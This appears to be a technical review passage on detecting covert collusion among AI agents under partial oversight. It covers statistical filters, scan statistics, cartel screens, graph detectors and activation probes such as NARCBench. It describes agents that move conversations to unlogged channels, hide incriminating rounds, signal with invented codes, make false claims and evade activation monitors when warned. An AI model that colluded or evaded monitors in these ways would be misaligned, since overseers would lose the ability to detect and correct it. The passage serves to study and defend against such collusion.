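This moves the belief a fifth of the way back towards 1% before each update, so older signs count for less.

If the monitor misses a round, the filter makes the prediction and skips the update. An overseer who sees only the first two rounds still has a belief of 4.3% after the fourth if the pair never changes, or 2.6% if the pair can change. Treating the two unseen rounds as rounds without a sign would wrongly lower the 4.3% to 2.4%, because it counts missing data as evidence of innocence.

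The 62% depends heavily on the two rates. If honest pairs raise the same objection in 10% of rounds rather than 5%, the same four observations give only 17.5%. The calculation also treats each round as independent evidence, but language-model agents reread the earlier discussion and often repeat themselves. If the objection in round 4 only repeats the one in round 3, it adds almost no evidence, and the belief should stay near 21%.

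### When agents influence what goes unseen

Skipping the update when log entries are missing is correct only if gaps are equally likely whether or not the agents are coordinating. This is true when the log fails at random. But if agents can move a conversation to an unlogged channel, the gap itself is evidence about whether they are coordinating.

Say the monitor misses 10% of rounds when the pair is honest and 40% when it is coordinating, because coordinating agents often move elsewhere. A gap now multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.10 = 4. The rounds that the monitor does see also count for less than before, because coordinating agents leave fewer of them visible. A visible sign multiplies the odds by (0.60 × 0.30)/(0.90 × 0.05) = 4, and a visible round without a sign by (0.60 × 0.70)/(0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49. For the sequence sign, none, gap, gap,

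$$\frac{1}{99}\times 4\times 0.49\times 4\times 4\approx 0.32,$$

so the belief is 24%, compared with 4% if the gaps were random.

Cleverer agents would hide incriminating rounds. If gaps still occur for innocent reasons in 10% of rounds, and coordinating agents also hide 80% of the rounds that would have shown the sign, a visible sign multiplies the odds of coordination by only 1.2, while a gap multiplies them by about 3.2. An overseer who still used the factor of 6 for each visible sign would badly overestimate its value and ignore the gaps, which now provide most of the evidence.

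With partial data, the filter's assumption that gaps are random is therefore the first to fail. The firm can use its ordinary records to measure how often honest agents leave gaps, but it can only guess how often colluding agents would, or stage some collusion to find out. A gap may also have an innocent cause that coincides with suspicious behaviour. If the logging software drops messages when traffic is heavy, and difficult purchases produce both heavy traffic and many objections, then gaps and suspicious signs will occur together in honest discussions too.

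### Probabilities for groups

So far the overseer has suspected one particular pair. Usually it doesn't know whom to suspect. Suppose the firm adds three more advisers, which makes eight. They form $2^8 - 1 - 8 = 247$ groups of two or more, and any of these could be the coalition. For each group $S$, the overseer can calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observations $x$ are if $S$ is colluding and if nobody is:

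$$\Lambda(S)=\frac{P(x\mid S \text{ colludes})}{P(x\mid \text{nobody colludes})}.$$

With $\pi(S)$ as the prior probability of coalition $S$ and $\pi_0$ as the prior probability that there is none, the belief in $S$ is

$$P(S\mid x)=\frac{\pi(S)\,\Lambda(S)}{\pi_0+\sum_{S'}\pi(S')\,\Lambda(S')}.$$

Suppose the monitor now counts how often each agent criticises supplier A without giving evidence. Colluders do this in 30% of rounds and honest agents in 5%. Once we know who is colluding, each agent's behaviour is independent of the others', so the ratio for a group is the product of its members' ratios. The prior probability of any coalition is again 1%, divided equally among the 247 groups. After ten rounds, the figures might be as follows.

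| Agent | Rounds with the sign | The agent's own ratio | Probability of membership, if a coalition exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 25.5 | 97% |
| 5 | 3 | 25.5 | 97% |
| 7 | 2 | 3.1 | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 28% |
| 2, 3, 6 and 8 | 0 | 0.05 | 5% each |

The probability that any coalition exists is only 16%. The overseer can be nearly certain that if a coalition exists, it includes agents 4 and 5, and still think that a coalition is unlikely. If it had suspected only this pair from the start, with the same 1% prior, its belief would now be 87%. Most of the difference comes from spreading that 1% over 247 groups. An independent reason to suspect a particular pair, such as a private channel between them, therefore matters a great deal, provided that the overseer had it before looking at the counts.

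If the monitor can't see agent 5's messages, agent 5 has a ratio of exactly 1. The probability of a coalition drops from 16% to 1.3%, close to its starting value. If there is a coalition, the probability that agent 5 belongs to it is 54%, compared with 51% before any evidence. The estimate for agent 5 barely changes, which is correct for an agent the monitor can't see. A program that prints only the most suspicious group would lose this information, because including agent 5 doesn't change a group's ratio.

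The first problem with this calculation is that it covers only the eight agents on the firm's list. If agent 4's partner is a supplier's agent that the firm has never logged, the true coalition is not among the 247 considered. Some of the evidence against agent 4 will then count against whichever visible agent looks most like a partner.

### Searching for the most suspicious group

Fifty agents form about $10^{15}$ groups of two or more, too many to list. A scan statistic is the highest score that any group reaches:

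$$F^*=\max_S\, \log \Lambda(S).$$

Epidemiologists use scan statistics to look for disease clusters when they don't know where a cluster might be. The overseer can look for a hidden coalition in the same way, by comparing $F^*$, the highest score of any group, with the highest scores in many harmless data sets, real or simulated. Comparing $F^*$ with the usual score of one group chosen in advance would be wrong, because the highest-scoring of many groups looks suspicious even when all the agents are honest.

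In the example with eight agents, the group of agents 4, 5 and 7 has the highest ratio, about 2,030. If all the agents are honest and the rates are right, some group scores at least this high in about 3 of every 1,000 ten-round discussions. The probability of a coalition, as calculated above, is still only 16%, because coalitions were rare to begin with. The 0.3% is how often honest agents would produce such a high score, not the probability that these agents are honest.

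When each agent's evidence counts separately, the best group is easy to find because it is all the agents with a ratio above 1. But if collusion shows only in how agents match each other, as with the coordinated coin flips, the overseer has to score whole groups. It can limit the search to small groups. Fifty agents form about 251,000 groups of two, three or four, which a computer can score quickly. The overseer can also search only groups whose members can message each other, which saves a lot of work but misses any coalition that communicates only on a channel missing from the firm's list. The same procedure works on other kinds of scores, including the numerical states inside models.

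The harmless comparison data can also mislead. If the overseer simulates independent agents, but the real ones run the same model and often make the same remark, honest groups will score higher than the simulation predicts. Recorded discussions among agents known to be honest make a better comparison, if the firm has any.

### Inferring collusion from what agents do

When the messages are hidden, the overseer may still see the agents' decisions and how they turned out. *Colosseum* uses these to measure regret, the reward that agents lost by not choosing better. In one of its three settings, agents acting for software engineers discuss a list of tasks, and then each claims one task or none. The team scores higher if it completes more tasks, prioritizes urgent ones and matches tasks to skills, and it loses points if two agents claim the same task. The other two settings involve moving patients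 and supplies around hospitals, and scheduling meetings.

Overall regret is the difference between the best score the team could have reached and the score it did reach. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have earned by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. If $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, $x$ is the full set of choices and $x_{-i}$ is everyone else's, then

$$\delta_i=\max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i',x_{-i})-r_i(x).$$

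An overseer can calculate a suspected coalition's advantage without reading the agents' messages. The advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition's members. Suppose six agents choose tasks, and two suspected colluders have regrets of 0 and 1 while the other four have regrets of 2, 3, 3 and 4. The coalition's advantage is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so on average the suspects came closer to their best available results than the others did.

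In its main experiment, *Colosseum* gave two randomly chosen agents a secret channel, without suggesting that they use it to collude, and compared the results with runs that had only the public channel. It repeated this with 19 language models. In a separate test, it told the agents to maximise their joint reward. A language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change after adding a secret channel | Without instructions to collude | With instructions |
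|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose conversation score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

A gain in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that the channel affected actions, because if it had no effect, 11 or more would still show a gain by chance about a third of the time. Chance would produce 15 or more only about 1% of the time, so the instructions probably did have an effect. In the paper's own test, the average gain in advantage without instructions was 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), while the conversation score rose by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). The secret channel therefore changed what agents said but had no detectable average effect on what they did.

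This is a problem for an overseer who can't read the private channel, because the measure that responded to the channel requires the messages, while the one that doesn't hardly changed. A follow-up with 50 pairs of runs did find a gain in advantage of 2.18 for one model, GPT-4.1-mini, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But the team had picked that model because its gain in the first experiment was large, and rightly calls the result exploratory. The design also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having extra room to talk.

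The hospital experiments show how an overseer who watches only the hospital's total output can miss a coalition. One agent controlled the supplies that all departments needed. When it belonged to a coalition whose members tried to benefit themselves without harming the total, overall regret was about the same as without a coalition, and the members' own regret was low, between 0.02 and 0.08 on a normalised scale. Members of a coalition of ordinary departments with the same instructions did worse, with regrets of 0.20 to 0.32, because they had fewer ways to influence the outcome.

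An overseer who sees only actions can also miss a failed attempt to collude. In one test, colluding agents running on Kimi-K2 made no significant gain, even when better tasks were available and they chose first. Someone reading their messages would have known they were trying to collude.

*Colosseum* assumes that the auditor already knows who is in the coalition, but an overseer with partial data usually doesn't. Six agents form 15 pairs, and unless all the agents do equally well, at least one pair will have a positive advantage in every honest run. The overseer would therefore have to compare the best pair's advantage (a scan statistic) with the best pair's advantage in honest runs. It would also need to know every agent's options and rewards. The firm's advisers have no separate rewards, so the firm could measure only overall regret. It might find, for example, that B's computers cost €4,000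 more than equally good ones from A, but honest agents also make mistakes that large.

The same study tested two remedies that need different amounts of access. The first was a monitor that read the private channel and announced any plotting to the whole group. Over 40 paired runs, it cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The second required no access to private messages. In the scheduling setting, colluders falsely claimed that a colleague was away all week, and showing every agent a reliable record of the colleague's availability reduced acceptance of the claim from 8 cases in 40 to none. For the firm, giving all five agents B's written offer would similarly stop a false warranty claim, whoever was behind it.

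### Screens for price-fixing

Competition authorities have a similar problem, since they can see prices but not secret meetings. They use cartel screens, which are statistical checks for patterns typical of collusion in market data. The consultancy Oxera (2018) describes screens that test for structural breaks, which are sudden, lasting changes in prices or margins, and screens that look for unusually stable prices, often using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

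Suppose a supplier's agent quotes 41, 57, 48, 53 and 46 (in thousands of euros) for similar orders over five months. The mean is 49 and the standard deviation is about 5.5, so the coefficient of variation is 11%. In the next five months it quotes 51, 52, 50, 55 and 52. The mean is now 52, the standard deviation is about 1.7 and the coefficient is 3%. Prices might have become higher and steadier because the suppliers stopped competing, or because a component became scarce and its price settled at a high level.

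The best-known weakness of screens is that honest firms' prices also move together when the firms face the same conditions. Suppose two suppliers' prices each equal a shared cost with a variance of 4 plus an independent part with a variance of 1. The correlation between their prices is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, although neither supplier responds to the other. Subtracting the shared cost reduces the correlation to 0. Competition Policy International, a publisher on competition law, describes a verification stage after screening that uses such controls for demand and cost. An investigator without the cost data can't make this correction, so under partial data the first assumption of a screen to fail is that the overseer has measured what the parties have in common.

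People who use and study screens don't treat them as proof of collusion. Harrington (2021), in *Cartel screening is for companies law firms and economic consultancies*, says that screening identifies markets worth investigating but would not convince a court by itself. Pachnou and Westrik (2022), in *Data screening tools in competition investigations*, report that authorities mostly use screens to start investigations or prioritise cases. According to the OECD (2013), screens can't distinguish explicit from tacit collusion. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD and so has an interest in the matter, warns against automatically treating parallel prices as wrongdoing. The correlation of 0.8 above illustrates why this warning is right.

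Competition Policy International's *Developments in Cartel Screening* warns that authorities can make errors when they apply a cartel screen outside the context it was designed for, and names access to good data as a major hurdle. An average over a whole market can also hide a cartel that includes only some of the firms. Idowu and colleagues describe work by Wallimann and colleagues, who calculate screens for subgroups of bidders and combine them with machine learning. These screens remain informative when only some bidders collude. The method resembles a scan over groups, and it needs bids from enough cartel members to form an informative subgroup.

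Agents that run the same model can also act alike without coordinating, but their overseer, unlike a competition authority, can run copies of them on the same purchase with no way to communicate. Suppose isolated copies of agents 4 and 5 raise the same objection to A in 25% of rounds. If the real agents do so in 26%, their agreement is little evidence of coordination. If they do so in 60%, communication has probably changed their behaviour, though the firm would still need to find out whether the communication was honest. Like replay, this control works only for the firm's own agents.

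### Scoring agents on a communication graph

A communication graph represents each agent as a point and each channel as a line between two points. Many recent detectors convert every agent's messages into lists of numbers and feed them, with the graph, into a graph neural network. Each layer of the network combines an agent's numbers with those of its neighbours. After two layers, an agent's numbers reflect the agents up to two steps away, so the detector can use information about which agents it has received messages from.

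*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers from "infected" agents, which start with the right answer and later adopt the attacker's. Its detection network takes as input each agent's latest reply, how that reply differs from the one before, and the average of the agent's replies so far. It then estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. Zhou and colleagues trained the network on simulated attacks in which the attackers were known. The system replaces suspected attackers with copies of agents it rates as trustworthy, and has a language model rewrite the replies of infected agents.

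Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, instead train on harmless runs only. Before an agent receives a message, the detector adds the message to that agent's state and simulates how its influence would spread through the graph. A decoder trained on harmless states tries to reconstruct the result, and a large reconstruction error suggests that the state is unusual. The threshold is

$$\tau = m + 3\times 1.4826\times \text{MAD},$$

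where $m$ is the median error in harmless runs and MAD is the median distance from $m$. With a median of 0.20 and a MAD of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.29. The detector flags the message if the error for any single agent, or for the group as a whole, is above its threshold.

Shi and colleagues include the score for the whole group because of a pilot with six agents, in which an attack on one agent changed the combined state by 52% but no single agent's state by more than 3%. Part of this apparently strong support for a joint view may come from how they measured change, because they divide each change by the size of the harmless state. If the combined state is an average of the agents' states, as is common, the gap can be this large only when the numbers in those states nearly cancel out and leave a small average to divide by.

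Both papers report large reductions in successful attacks:

| Detector and test | Without a defence | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| INFA-Guard, false claims about common-sense questions | 59.3% | 23.3% |
| INFA-Guard, attacks through tools | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| INFA-Guard, false entries in memory | 38.3% | 6.1% |
| SAIGuard, average of four kinds of attack | 34.6% | 5.4% |

The INFA-Guard figures are the share of agents that gave wrong or harmful answers after three rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the agents' model. They describe the group after the repairs, so they don't measure how often the detector accused the right agent. Zhou and colleagues say that INFA-Guard had the lowest rate in every scenario, but in their own results with Qwen3 as the agents' model, a competing defence called AgentSafe reduced tool attacks to 0.3%, against 3.7% for INFA-Guard. Shi and colleagues measure detection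 directly on memory attacks, where 98% of the flagged messages were harmful and the detector caught 99% of the harmful messages.

These attacks put wrong answers or dangerous instructions into a group that was otherwise trying to do its job. The results don't show that either detector would recognise two agents that quietly prefer supplier B and give plausible reasons for it.

### When part of the graph is missing

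Both detectors assume that the overseer knows the whole graph. SAIGuard uses a complete table of who can message whom, as well as each agent's role, memory, tools and history. INFA-Guard uses every agent's replies and the messages on every channel. Zhou and colleagues report no test with missing agents or channels, and neither do Shi and colleagues in their main experiments. Both teams varied the shape of the graph and tested larger groups, with up to 50 agents for INFA-Guard and 80 for SAIGuard, but the detectors could still see every agent.

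INFA-Guard's rules suggest that it would make mistakes if the monitor could not see every agent. Zhou and colleagues argue that an infected agent must have an attacker or another infected agent among its neighbours. Their proof assumes that an honest agent never adopts a wrong answer by itself and that the graph contains everyone who could have misled it. If the monitor sees a random 90% of agents, about 19% of channels have at least one end out of view.

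Suppose an unlogged agent gives agent 3 a false claim, and the detector has no other suspects. The detector smooths agent 3's infection score by adding 30% of the new score to 70% of the old smoothed one. If the smoothed score was 0.60 and the new score is 0.70, the result is 0.63. The rise of 0.03 is below the detector's limit of 0.05, and no known attacker is within two steps, so the detector clears agent 3. If the new score is 0.90, the smoothed score rises by 0.09 to 0.69. The detector then attributes the rise to one of agent 3's neighbours and accuses the visible neighbour with the highest score, however low. If it labels this neighbour an attacker, the system replaces an honest agent and leaves the real source in place.

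SAIGuard has no rule for blaming a neighbour, but it simulates influence only along known channels, so it never checks messages sent on hidden ones. Training it on harmless runs with the same channels missing might help it learn what normal work looks like from that partial view, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A detector that needs less access isn't necessarily a better choice. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume a defender who sees only the task and what the agents write. Their system, AgentXposed, gives agents a personality questionnaire, interrogates the suspicious ones, then redirects or removes them. Xie and colleagues report high accuracy against their own attacks, but in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the version that removes agents lowered the share of wrong answers to common-sense questions only from 59.3% to 49.0%. On school mathematics problems,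 the share rose from 18.0% to 35.7%, perhaps because the system removed agents that had the right answer.

An overseer can run the missing test on its own records. The firm could take records of staged purchases in which it knows who colluded, delete one agent or one channel at a time, and rerun the detector. With five agents and the 20 one-way channels between them, each purchase gives 25 further tests. If deleting a colluder often makes the detector accuse an honest agent, the firm shouldn't let the detector remove agents automatically while the private channel is unlogged.

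## Reading the agents' internal activations

The firm's monitor can't read the private channel between agents 4 and 5. But the model that writes each agent's public messages has the private ones in its context, and they affect its activations, the numerical states inside it. A monitor that reads activations might detect signs of a secret plan without access to the channel. In April 2026, researchers reported nearly perfect detection of collusion from activations. But in November, a re-examination found that detectors of this kind mostly detect that an agent has been told to collude, whether or not it complies.

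### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token (5,120 numbers in the open model Qwen3-32B). A probe takes these lists as input.

Rose and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark NARCBench in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, instruct some agents in a discussion to collude and record every agent's activations at the last token of its public messages, in a few middle layers. They rescale each number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate colluders from honest agents. Scaled to length 1, the weights form a direction $d$, and an agent with activations $z$ gets the score

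$$s = z\cdot d = \sum_k z_k d_k.$$

If each token's activation had only two numbers and $d = (0.8, 0.6)$, an agent with activation $(2, 1)$ would score 2.2 and an agent with activation $(-0.5, 0.5)$ would score −0.1.

AcMAS, a detector from Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, learns only what normal work looks like. It scales activations $h$ from harmless runs to length 1, averages them into a prototype $\mu$, and measures how far an agent's activations point away from it:

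$$\delta = 1-\left\langle \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},\mu\right\rangle.$$

The detector needs examples of attacks only to set its threshold. Xu and colleagues report an F1 score (which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.94 when agents work in rounds, compared with 0.72 for detectors that use the communication graph. When agents work at irregular times, the scores are 0.93 for their detector and 0.38 for the graph-based ones.

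### Combining scores from several agents

Suppose the firm's five agents score 0.1, −0.3, 0.2, 2.4 and 2.0. Peak Suspicion, the simplest of the five rules in NARCBench, takes the highest score, 2.4. Deception Split subtracts the mean of the other agents' scores from the mean of the top two, which gives 2.2 − 0 = 2.2. If discussing fraud adds 2 to every score, Peak Suspicion rises to 4.4, while Deception Split stays at 2.2. A third rule, the Asymmetry Probe, feeds the Deception Split and the mean, range and variance of the scores into another small classifier.

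The other two rules use the activations themselves. Sorted Concatenation joins all the agents' activations end to end, in order of their scores, and trains a classifier on the result. Activation Alignment measures the average similarity between the activations of every pair of agents.

Deception Split assumes that two agents collude. A scan statistic, which searches for the most suspicious group, drops this assumption. Mohsin and Rahman, who carried out the November re-examination in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, score each possible coalition $C$ by

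$$S(C)=\frac{\bar{x}_C-\bar{x}_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1/|C|+1/|\text{rest}|}},$$

where the bars are mean scores and the denominator allows for the size of the group. For the firm, agent 4 alone scores 1.70, agents 4 and 5 together score 2.41, and adding agent 3 lowers this to 1.79. The monitor therefore names agents 4 and 5. It never has to list all the groups, because the best group of any size consists of that many top-scoring agents.

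### NARCBench

The core of NARCBench is 50 committee cases from 17 fields, such as medicine, auditing and hiring. In one, four agents on a hospital committee decide which of two patients gets a liver, and two of them have private instructions to favour the patient the hospital's largest donor prefers. The two colluders first talk in private, then all four agents discuss the case for three rounds and give a recommendation. Each case also has a run without collusion. Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders voted for their target and their messages showed coordination.

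They trained the probe on these committees and applied it unchanged to other tasks. Six kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing, have different roles and turn-taking. In a blackjack game, one player tracks the cards and signals the count to a partner in ordinary table talk, using a code the pair invents for that game. One pair agreed that a question meant a bad count and an enthusiastic remark meant a good one.

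The table shows the AUROC of the worst and best of the five rules.

| Model | Committees in unseen fields | Six other kinds of task | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

On blackjack, the best rule for each model is nearly perfect, but an overseer would have to choose a rule before seeing the results. For example, Activation Alignment was the best rule for GPT-OSS-20B (0.99) and the worst for DeepSeek-R1 (0.76). Rose and colleagues argue that no single rule is likely to be best for every coalition size and signal strength.

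Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups on most tasks. With eight Qwen3-32B agents instead of four, Peak Suspicion fell from 0.84 to between 0.51 and 0.63 on the six tasks other than Blackjack, depending on how many agents colluded. On Blackjack, it stayed close to 1.00.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best rule for Llama caught only 38% of collusion on the six other tasks. The false-alarm rate is also hard to estimate from so few honest runs. Blackjack has 20 per model, and a monitor that raises no false alarms in 20 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

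Language models that read only the table talk did much worse at first. Qwen3-32B caught 1 of 20 colluding pairs, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not. Given examples from the committees, which the probes had also learned from, Claude caught 11 of 20 with no false alarms. Given a description and examples of card counting, it caught all 20, again with no false alarms. The text therefore contained the evidence, and the probes' advantage was that they needed no examples of this kind of collusion.

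In all these runs, only the colluders had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried a setting where no agent is told to collude. Two agents must accept or reject each other's work, but a limit on message length stops them from checking it properly, and they often accept it anyway. Across 480 rounds, the five rules scored between 0.49 and 0.73. It is unclear how many of these rounds were collusion and how many were poor judgement.

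### Scores that come from the vote

Mohsin and Rahman built a larger benchmark to find out what such detectors respond to. It reuses the 50 committee cases with groups of three to eight agents, where the number of colluders ranges from one to all but one. It also adds a second task, in which a board reviews code with a hidden flaw. They report 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes. The committee figure seems to exclude 700 ordinary honest discussions and 1,100 in which agents chose for themselves whether to take part. Most of the agents run on Qwen3-14B.

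Collusion on committees succeeded in 412 of 1,000 attempts, where success means that every colluder voted for the target. A monitor tested on successful collusion after the vote can therefore detect it from the votes alone. A rule that flags any discussion with a vote for the target reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without using the text or the activations, but it can't detect anything before the vote. Two language models acting as judges scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

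Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench scores its committees after the vote. NARCBench's own description is inconsistent. According to one appendix, the committee activations come from the three rounds of discussion, but according to another, they come from the final recommendation. Either way, its committee tests leave out failed attempts, which an overseer would also want to catch.

### Agents who refuse the instruction

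In 300 committee episodes, some agents received the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided not to collude. They then refused in the private channel. A monitor that detects the decision to collude should give these agents low scores.

A probe trained with the NARCBench method on the new committee data did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the AcMAS detector from its description because its code was not public. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of agents coordinating honestly in private and 19% of ordinary honest agents, though the original might do somewhat better.

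Some of the agents counted as refusers may actually have colluded. An automatic check suggested that agents sided with the target in about 24% of the refusal episodes, though nobody checked these episodes by hand. Such errors could not explain a score of 0.46, because even if a quarter of the refusers were really colluders, a probe that separated the rest perfectly would still score about 0.88.

A probe trained with refusers and other innocent look-alikes as negative examples separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00, and before the vote it caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. But the refusers' prompts still differed from the colluders' by one note, and the probe could be responding to that. Mohsin and Rahman therefore removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context and reran the model on the same public messages. The AUROC fell to 0.61.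 It fell less in three repetitions, to 0.75 on code review, 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B and 0.77 with Qwen3-32B, so the instruction probably accounts for most of the signal, though not all.

The probe may have done worse with the instruction cut out partly because its training data included no such contexts, and classifiers tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs. But other evidence also suggests that the probe responds partly to the instruction itself. In some episodes, the colluders had the instruction in their context but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of those episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted on the instruction.

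Even trivial differences between the groups being compared can produce a good score. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was 0.54.

### Collusion that never shows in public

Probes usually beat monitors that read the conversation, but this may just be because the conversation contains little to find. In 57% of attempts at collusion in committees, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Most of these attempts failed, but an overseer would still want to know about them.

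Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message argued for, to estimate what a reader of the public record could achieve. Three people checked a sample of 60 messages, and their majority agreed with 97% of the labels. Mohsin and Rahman then gave a classifier every agent's position in every round. The table compares this classifier with other monitors on 1,000 attempts and 1,900 innocent discussions, all scored before the vote.

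| Monitor | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using everyone's public positions | 5% | 0.68 |
| Probe trained by the NARCBench method | 6% | 0.78 |
| Classifier using word counts | 20% | 0.68 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as a judge | 25% | 0.67 |
| Probe trained with refusers and other look-alikes | 86% | 0.99 |

The paper treats the 5% as an upper limit for monitors that read the public record. Two text monitors in the table did better, presumably by picking up tone or wording, so the limit applies only to monitors that rely on what agents argue for. The 25% is not an upper limit, since a better reader might catch more. On code review, where 52% of attempts never showed in public, the classifier using positions caught 36%.

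The 86% looks less impressive after the tests with refusers, because much of the probe's lead comes from detecting an instruction that the other monitors don't have access to. A simple classifier given the agents' prompts and private messages caught 49%. The probe detects the instruction in more wordings than a classifier based on word counts can, which would be useful if an attacker had hidden it in a document that the overseer doesn't log.

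### What the activations hold besides the instruction

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instruction and told them they could choose whether to go along. By the looser of two definitions, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. Both groups had the instruction, so a probe trained to separate them can't use it. Under the stricter definition, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on unseen cases. It scored 0.93 on the colluders and refusers in the main benchmark, and 0.73 after the instruction was gone. So the activations carry some information about the decision.

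This probe is a weak alarm. It caught 19% of committee attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, and 45% once its training data also included honest agents in several other situations. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly, so it seems to respond partly to any private agreement. Adding more examples of joiners to the training data made little or no difference.

Training can also give a model a goal without any instruction. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies and another on honest coordinators' replies, then gave both the same honest prompt. The first copy voted for the target 96% of the time, and the second never did. The probe trained with refusers separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and the probe trained on free choices did so with 0.93. Both probes still worked on public messages sent before any colluder had publicly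 argued for the target (0.99 and 0.89).

Neither probe was ready to serve as an alarm on these agents. At the threshold set on the main benchmark, the first probe flagged every discussion with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of those with the honest copy. The second caught only 14% of the discussions with the trained-in goal and raised no false alarms. The test covers only ten cases, and the probes may respond to a trace that the colluders' writing style left in the model rather than to a goal.

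Mohsin and Rahman suggest that probes mainly detect a collusive goal that the agent holds and has not refused, regardless of where the goal came from. A further experiment fits this interpretation. Erasing the probe's direction from colluders' activations while they wrote cut their success rate from 41% to 26%, and erasing a random direction did not lower it. Adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude. The model apparently uses this direction when it colludes, but something else determines whether it colludes.

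### An alarm during the discussion

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a live version of the probe trained with refusers detected 93% of attempts during the discussion, usually in the same round the instruction arrived. The scan statistic also identified the right coalition before the vote without being given its size. Both results mostly reflect which agents had received the instruction.

If the firm records the highest score in each of 999 honest discussions and sets the threshold at the 990th lowest, a new honest discussion has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it. This guarantee requires the new discussion to be like the old ones. When Mohsin and Rahman gave the agents instructions with wording that was absent from the probe's training data, honest agents with private instructions scored higher than expected, and the false-alarm rate exceeded its target. Setting the threshold on honest discussions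 with another unfamiliar wording brought the rate close to its target again. It was 1.0% for a target of 1%, and 5.6% for a target of 5%, with 86% of attempts caught.

A threshold set on one task can also produce too many false alarms on another. The probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.97 when it moved between committees and code review, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. Telling the agents that a monitor was reading their activations, and telling colluders to evade it, lowered the scores and cut recall from 87% to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. The firm should therefore reset the threshold whenever it rewrites its agents' prompts, which requires only examples of honest discussions.

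### A checklist for testing a monitor

Most of these checks apply equally to monitors that read text. The table adapts the protocol in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* to the firm's purchases.

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Score every attempt before the vote, including failed ones | The monitor only reads the result |
| Include agents who received the instruction and refused, and agents who coordinate honestly | It flags anyone with a private instruction or channel |
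| Remove the instruction from the context and score the same messages again | It depends on the instruction, or on a note about refusing |
| Give all the agents the same prompt and let them choose | It cannot detect the decision |
| Train a classifier on message length, speaking order and group size alone | The staged cases differ in trivial ways |
| Measure how well a reader of the public positions can do | The text monitors lose because there is little to read |
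| Train the goal into a model and leave out the instruction | The monitor misses goals that come from training |
| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with enough honest cases | A high AUROC hides a useless alarm |
| Set the threshold on new wordings and new tasks | The promised false-alarm rate does not hold |

Most tests have too few honest cases to show that false alarms are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest discussions with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A firm that buys computers probably can't fine-tune a model, but in a few days it could stage refusals, score before the vote and try the trivial classifier. If the monitor flags refusers as often as colluders, the firm can still use it to find out which agents received a suspicious instruction, but shouldn't use it to accuse them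 of colluding.

A monitor that passes every check may still miss collusion that agents begin without being told to. On published episodes from the setting where two agents accept each other's work, the probe trained with refusers scored 0.50. A classifier that counted words scored 0.89, because those agents discussed the arrangement openly.

### Who can read the activations

Rose and colleagues list who has access to a model's activations: companies that run their own agents' models, evaluators who test a model before release, anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights are public), and providers that run closed models for customers. A firm that uses a closed model through a provider's interface gets only text back, so it has to rely on the provider's probes.

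The firm may not need a probe to find an instruction given to its own agents, because it can log their prompts and everything they read. A probe is most useful when the instruction arrives by a route the firm doesn't log, or when an agent's goal comes from training.

When agents belong to different companies, probably nobody has access to all the activations. If agents 4 and 5 run on models from two providers, each provider could run its own probe, express the score relative to its own honest traffic, and send the firm one number per message. Peak Suspicion, Deception Split and the scan statistic could work with those numbers. Activation Alignment and Sorted Concatenation could not, because they need the activations themselves, and the two models' lists of activations differ in length and meaning. AcMAS keeps a separate prototype for each type of model for a similar reason.

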